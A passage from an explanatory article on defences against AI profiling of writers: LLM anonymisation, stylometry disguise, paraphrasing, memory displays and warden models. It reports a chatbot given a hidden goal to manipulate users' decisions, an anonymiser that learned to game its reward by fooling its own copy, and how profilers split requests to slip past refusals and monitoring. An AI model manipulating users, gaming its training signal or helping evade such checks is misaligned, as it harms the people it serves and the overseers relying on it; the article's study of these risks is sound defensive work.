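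The standard way of scoring such software, by the share of clues it removes, also overstates how well it protects writers. Suppose someone writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and that they are 25 now. Either remark gives away their age, so software that deletes only one of them scores 50% but leaves the writer no better protected. Staab and colleagues instead gave the edited text to a language model and counted how many traits it could still infer.

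Researchers tested masking on 426 of the Reddit profiles from their earlier experiment. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the traits from the original comments, and still inferred 66.3% after Microsoft's Azure Language Service had masked the details it recognised.

### Editing against a simulated profiler

Staab's team then used language models to do the editing. One model infers the writer's traits and lists the clues it used. Another removes those clues or makes them vaguer, and the first model repeats the inference on the new version. The process stops when the first model can no longer infer anything, or after a set number of rounds.

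With GPT-4 in both roles, accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. When GPT-4 edited the comments without seeing the guesses, accuracy after five rounds was about ten percentage points higher. A program that only paraphrased the comments hardly protected the writers. People also have difficulty hiding traits when they edit by hand. In the *Beyond PII* experiment, only 28% of their rewrites hid the trait.

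The method hides precise facts better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the right city in 1.3% of cases but the right country in 46.1%. Some of the remaining correct guesses relied on stereotypes. For example, a model will guess that someone discussing shades of lipstick is a woman even after every direct reference to their sex is removed, and the only way to prevent this is to change the topic of the text.

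In a study with 50 participants, most raters would have accepted 93% of the AI-edited texts as replacements for the originals in an online conversation, compared with 37% of the texts Azure had masked with asterisks. Each round of AI editing cost less than four cents per comment but also removed some of what the writer had wanted to say.

### Anonymising text on the writer's own device

Asking a company's chatbot to anonymise a text reveals the original to the company. Running a model on the writer's own computer avoids this, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that small local models can ruin a text when they anonymise it.

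Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained a model with eight billion parameters for this purpose. It writes eight versions of each text, and a fixed copy of the model tries to infer the writer's traits from each one. The privacy score is

privacy = 0.7 × (1 − share of traits guessed) + 0.3 × (1 − average confidence of the guesses)

If the copy guesses two of eight traits with an average confidence of 50%, the score is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675. This score makes up nine tenths of the reward. The rest depends on whether the text is readable, keeps its meaning and adds nothing false. Training then makes the model more likely to write versions that score above the average of their group.

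The researchers had to penalise versions less than half as long as the original, because a nearly empty text reveals nothing. They also had to penalise wrong guesses as well as right ones. When they penalised only right guesses, the model learned to disguise clues just enough to make its own copy guess wrong, but a stronger model could still interpret them.

They tested the result on 723 SynthPAI comments, with a newer model, GLM-5, as the profiler:

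| Who edited the comments | Traits inferred correctly | Meaning kept (1 = all) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 62.0% | 1.00 |
| Azure | 61.0% | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 |

A meaning score of 0.42 suggests that many comments lost the writer's point. On 500 harder comments, the most private setting kept even less of the meaning, and GLM-5 still inferred 33.2% of the traits. Accuracy at inferring income fell only from 56.1% to 53.6% on the main set. Each round takes about 14 seconds, and the model may need five rounds. Its training covered only eight traits, which don't include health or politics, so it may miss the facts people most want to hide.

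Some texts can lose more meaning than others and still serve their purpose. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) criticises most anonymisation methods for ignoring why someone mentioned a personal detail. A nurse who asks how to sleep after night shifts can leave out the name of the hospital but not the shifts. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) points out that researchers need the exact diagnosis in medical records even when the patient has to stay unidentifiable.

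*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) argues that a profiler can still analyse whatever remains after a text is anonymised. The paper therefore proposes anonymising the text and adding a specially chosen string that makes the profiling model refuse. The string is a weak defence on its own, since a profiler who notices it can delete it or try another model.

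### Disguising a style by hand or by translation

The anonymisers above target what people say, but a writer whose style is well known may also need to hide that style. In 2012, Michael Brennan and colleagues reported that untrained people could defeat stylometry just by trying to write differently. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, repeated the experiment with new writers and added a control group.

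Each participant supplied about 6,500 words of earlier writing and then described their neighbourhood in about 500 words. Some wrote normally and some tried to hide their style. Others read part of *The Road* and imitated its author, Cormac McCarthy. The researchers also put the normal essays through Google Translate and back into English. A conventional program, which counted features such as function words and letter combinations, then had to pick each essay's author from ten candidates:

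| How people wrote the essay | Correct author picked |
|---|---|
| Normally | 36.6% |
| Normally, then translated into German and Japanese and back | 28.9% |
| Normally, then translated into German and back | 26.5% |
| Normally, then translated into Japanese and back | 23.6% |
| Imitating McCarthy | 21.5% |
| Trying to hide their style | 14.0% |
| Guessing at random | 10.0% |

The control group shows why the original study exaggerated the benefit of disguise. Brennan's team compared the program's accuracy on the disguised essays with its accuracy on the writers' earlier texts, where recurring subjects helped it identify the author. The disguised essays were about a neighbourhood, so the program would have lost that help even if the writers had disguised nothing.

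Deliberate disguise still worked, but the exact figures are uncertain because only 17 to 27 people wrote under each instruction. The researchers drew their 1,000 sets of candidates from these same people, so the very small P-values are weak evidence of how well disguise would work for other writers. Imitation also worked less well than general disguise, whereas the original study found the opposite.

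Disguising a text's style by machine-translating it into another language and back takes no skill, but it can introduce errors and leave identifying details in place. A "T-bar installator" became "T-bar information", while one person's misspelling, "optomistic", was still there after translation into German and back. A habitual misspelling like that could identify the writer. Wang and colleagues also warn whistleblowers not to use online translation, because an employer or government that monitors internet traffic may notice it. They found no maintained tool for disguising style that a non-technical person could use.

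### AI paraphrasing against current models

A current language model can name people without a list of ten candidates, using the content of a text as well as its style. Desai and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing protects writers from such models. They had Gemini 4 Argon write two new versions of each text that kept the content but made the author's style less recognisable. Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the original writers from these versions.

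| Texts | Model naming the author | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews by six volunteers | Both | about 41% | about 15% |
| Signed journal reviews | Both | 21–24% | about 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Language-technology papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

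Rewriting protected the private reviews most, though they came from only six people. It protected stories and papers least, probably because paraphrasing preserves a story's plot and a paper's methods. The people most at risk also benefited least. Of 34 stories by authors very familiar to Opus 5.5, the model named the author of 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. The researchers did not test Fable 5.2 on the rewritten texts, so the protection against the best model is unknown.

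AI rewriting can also be detected. In a separate test, Fable 5.2 detected AI prose in 81% of texts where a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the words. A reviewer who paraphrases a report with AI to stay anonymous may therefore be accused of having a chatbot write it.

Deleting old posts may keep them out of future training data and away from an agent that searches the web, but only if nobody has already copied them. It won't remove anything an existing model has learned about their author.

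### What AI editing does to a writer's voice

Many people already have AI edit their writing for reasons unrelated to privacy. In research that appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, Sourati and colleagues examined what this does to the clues in a text. They had three older models polish writing by people who had filled in questionnaires, then used classifiers to predict the writers' traits. The table gives average F1 scores:

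| Trait | Original text | After AI editing | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |

Editing removed about 85% of the classifiers' advantage over guessing for age, but only around 40% for the other three traits. These figures probably overstate the protection, because the classifiers had learned from unedited writing and a profiler could train new ones on edited writing. The original classifiers also relied on statistical patterns in the wording, whereas a language model can reason from a remark about school runs or a pension.

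After AI editing, the classifiers more often labelled writers as older, male or Democratic, even when the writers were Republicans. So a writer who relies on AI editing to hide their politics may end up with a false political label instead of none.

The same editing makes people's writing more alike. Across the models and collections of text, it generally reduced the variation in writing complexity between authors, by 21% to 50% where the reduction was significant. In one example, a captive in a story strains against a chair and can still twist from side to side. When asked for academic prose, the model changed this to "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained". Few writers would accept such an obvious change in a story, but milder changes are easy to accept one at a time.

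Some of the lost variation is useful to doctors and psychologists. Conscientiousness was significantly correlated with the use of negative emotion words in the original texts, but not after editing. Swearing and angry words were still informative. Sourati's team warns that editing could also make depression or suicidal thoughts harder to recognise in writing. They didn't test this on patients, but it is a good reason for people not to polish messages telling a doctor how they feel.

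### Memory settings and profile displays

Turning off a chatbot's memory limits what the company carries into later conversations, but users then have to repeat themselves. Turning it off doesn't affect the guesses the model makes about the user from the current chat.

Showing users the model's inferences about them would reveal those that do not appear in any memory list. Chen and colleagues used their probes to build a dashboard that shows users what the model appears to have inferred about their age, gender, education and social class, and lets them change those inferences. A user who saw "low income" beside a list of flights could correct it and ask again.

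Such displays have three weaknesses. Probes trained on obvious cues did badly on natural conversations, so the display may be wrong. Changing one trait can change the model's assumptions about the user's other traits. And only someone with access to the model's activations can build such a display, so users of ChatGPT or Claude would depend on OpenAI or Anthropic to offer one.

### Rephrasing a question before sending it

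Dash and colleagues developed a tool called Attribution Shield to keep personal facts out of a chatbot's memory. It predicts what ChatGPT would save from a message, warns the user if this is sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting cannabis.

The researchers tested the tool on about 36 messages that had led ChatGPT to save a memory. GPT-4o rated the reworded message as less revealing about the user than the original in 94% or 100% of cases, depending on the tool's setup. Two of the researchers judged that the reworded messages still got a useful answer 87% or 91% of the time.

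This test was small and addressed an easy question. It showed that the new messages sound less personal, but the researchers didn't check whether ChatGPT then saved fewer memories. Someone who asks how to quit cannabis probably uses it, and a model can infer this even if the message doesn't contain the word "I". The tool is also least suitable when the consequences are most serious. One user in the data asked about diabetes and described their symptoms and a blood test result, and the answer depends on those details.

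### A second model that warns the user

The defences described so far try to keep information from a profiler. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a defence for the last step, when a chatbot is already trying to manipulate someone. A second model, the warden, reads the conversation and can privately warn the user after each of the chatbot's messages. It can't see the chatbot's hidden reasoning or block its replies.

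In the experiment, 120 people made four decisions with an AI's help. They hired a candidate, chose an investment, picked a business strategy and decided which files a coding assistant could open. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards a fund with high broker fees. It succeeded 65.4% of the time when people had no warden (a second AI model on their side) and 30.4% when they had one. The warden was an older, weaker model than the manipulator, so a warden may not need to be the best model available.

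The warden helped least with hiring, where it reduced the manipulator's success by 19 percentage points, a difference that was not significant. It also made people more suspicious of honest assistants, and they were 8.6 points less likely to make the choice an honest AI recommended. In the hiring task, for instance, the warden sometimes mistook a fair discussion of two candidates for an attempt to steer the user.

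Whether this price is worth paying depends on how common manipulation is. If a share m of conversations is manipulative and all mistakes are equally bad, a warden prevents more mistakes than it causes when

35.0 × m > 8.6 × (1 − m)

The warden prevents more bad decisions than it spoils good ones only when more than about 20% of conversations are manipulative. If one conversation in 100 were manipulative, then over 1,000 conversations the warden would prevent three or four bad decisions and spoil about 85 good ones. Some mistakes were less harmful than others, though. People who became wary of an honest coding assistant mostly offered it a single file instead of a whole folder, which did little harm. Switching a warden on for loans, investments and file permissions would therefore make more sense than using it for every chat.

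A warden also has to read everything the user writes, so it could be used to profile them too. A shop that ran its own warden would have little reason to make it strict, so the user or someone they trust should choose it. The experiment doesn't show how well a warden would work against a manipulator that had learned to avoid its warnings.

Giving the manipulator each person's questionnaire results did not significantly increase its success, which fits the small gains from tailoring found in most other experiments. A warden that checked only for personalised arguments would miss most of the manipulation.

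### When models refuse to name a writer

Developers can train a model to refuse requests to identify people. In tests by Desai and colleagues, the two models that refused most often, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, did so on fewer than 2% of the texts. Fable 5.2 also sometimes answered that the author was "anonymous". Only 50 of its 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person.

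Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments through the API, but for 323, or about 26%, through Claude Code. The model was the same, so the product around it must have changed the result, perhaps through the instructions it adds. Anthropic could therefore make refusals far more common. But refusals protect people little while a version that refuses less often is for sale, since a harasser can use the API instead.

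More refusals would block some legitimate requests. Scholars ask who wrote disputed documents, and someone who receives a threatening letter may want to know who sent it. A sensible rule might allow questions about published literature but prohibit identifying private people from their anonymous writing. But a model often can't distinguish the two, and people can lie about where a text came from.

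### Why ordinary requests are hard to refuse

A careful profiler can avoid making a recognisable request to unmask a forum user by splitting the work into smaller tasks. The matching system that Lermen and colleagues built uses steps such as summarising someone's posts, searching for similar descriptions and picking the best match from a shortlist. A recruiter might ask for the same summary, and a librarian merging duplicate records might ask for the same comparison. If the profiler sends each request in a separate conversation, none of them reveals the purpose.

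Even an accurate filter would mostly stop people who mean no harm. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests to summarise a person's posts comes from someone trying to unmask them, and that a filter stops 90% of these and 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would stop 90 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. In practice, harmful requests may look exactly like harmless ones, in which case no filter could do even this well.

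Refusals work better once the combined steps reveal the purpose of a task. If an agent has read an anonymous account and is now searching for its owner's employer, it is clearly trying to identify the owner, and the developer can stop it there. This only works for models that the developer runs, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its refusals by training it further.

### Monitoring and limits on bulk data

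Looking at patterns across many requests can help a developer detect profiling. Someone who asks who wrote one essay is probably curious, but an account that asks this about 5,000 anonymous reviews is probably trying to identify the reviewers. Such monitoring is possible, since Anthropic has reported finding companies that used Claude's answers to train their own models. But Desai's team used one standard prompt to get answers about more than 15,000 peer reviews, so repetition alone evidently didn't get them blocked. Monitoring also requires the developer to analyse what its customers write, and a profiler can avoid it by running a model on their own computer.

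Platforms can make it harder to collect people's writing in bulk. Reddit began charging heavy users of its API in 2023, and has since let members hide their posts and comments from their profile pages. These measures should hinder a system that needs someone's whole history or compares 89,000 accounts. They don't protect against a model that can identify a writer from a single comment, and they don't restrict the platform itself or the companies it sells data to.

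Limits on access also came late for anyone who had already posted. Staab and colleagues note that several large public collections already contained the comments in their Reddit experiment. The limits also restrict honest researchers, including those who want to check what a platform or an AI company does with people's writing.

### Developers' rules and tests

Developers also publish rules for their customers. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies ban profiling people's private information without their authorisation, inferring their sensitive attributes and exploiting their vulnerabilities. Such rules give the company grounds to close an account, but they don't prevent the first offence, and customers can't see how often the company enforces them.

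Tests are more informative, though companies disagree about how much attention to give to manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability in its main safety framework and said it would address the risk through usage rules and misuse investigations. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September.

A test of how persuasive a model is would still miss much of the danger, including whether the model uses a customer's money trouble to sell them a voucher and how readily it names the author of an anonymous post. Outside researchers have had to measure both, but developers could run the same tests before each release. They could also publish separate results for the API and each product, since a single refusal rate for Fable 5.2 would have hidden the difference between 1% and 26%.
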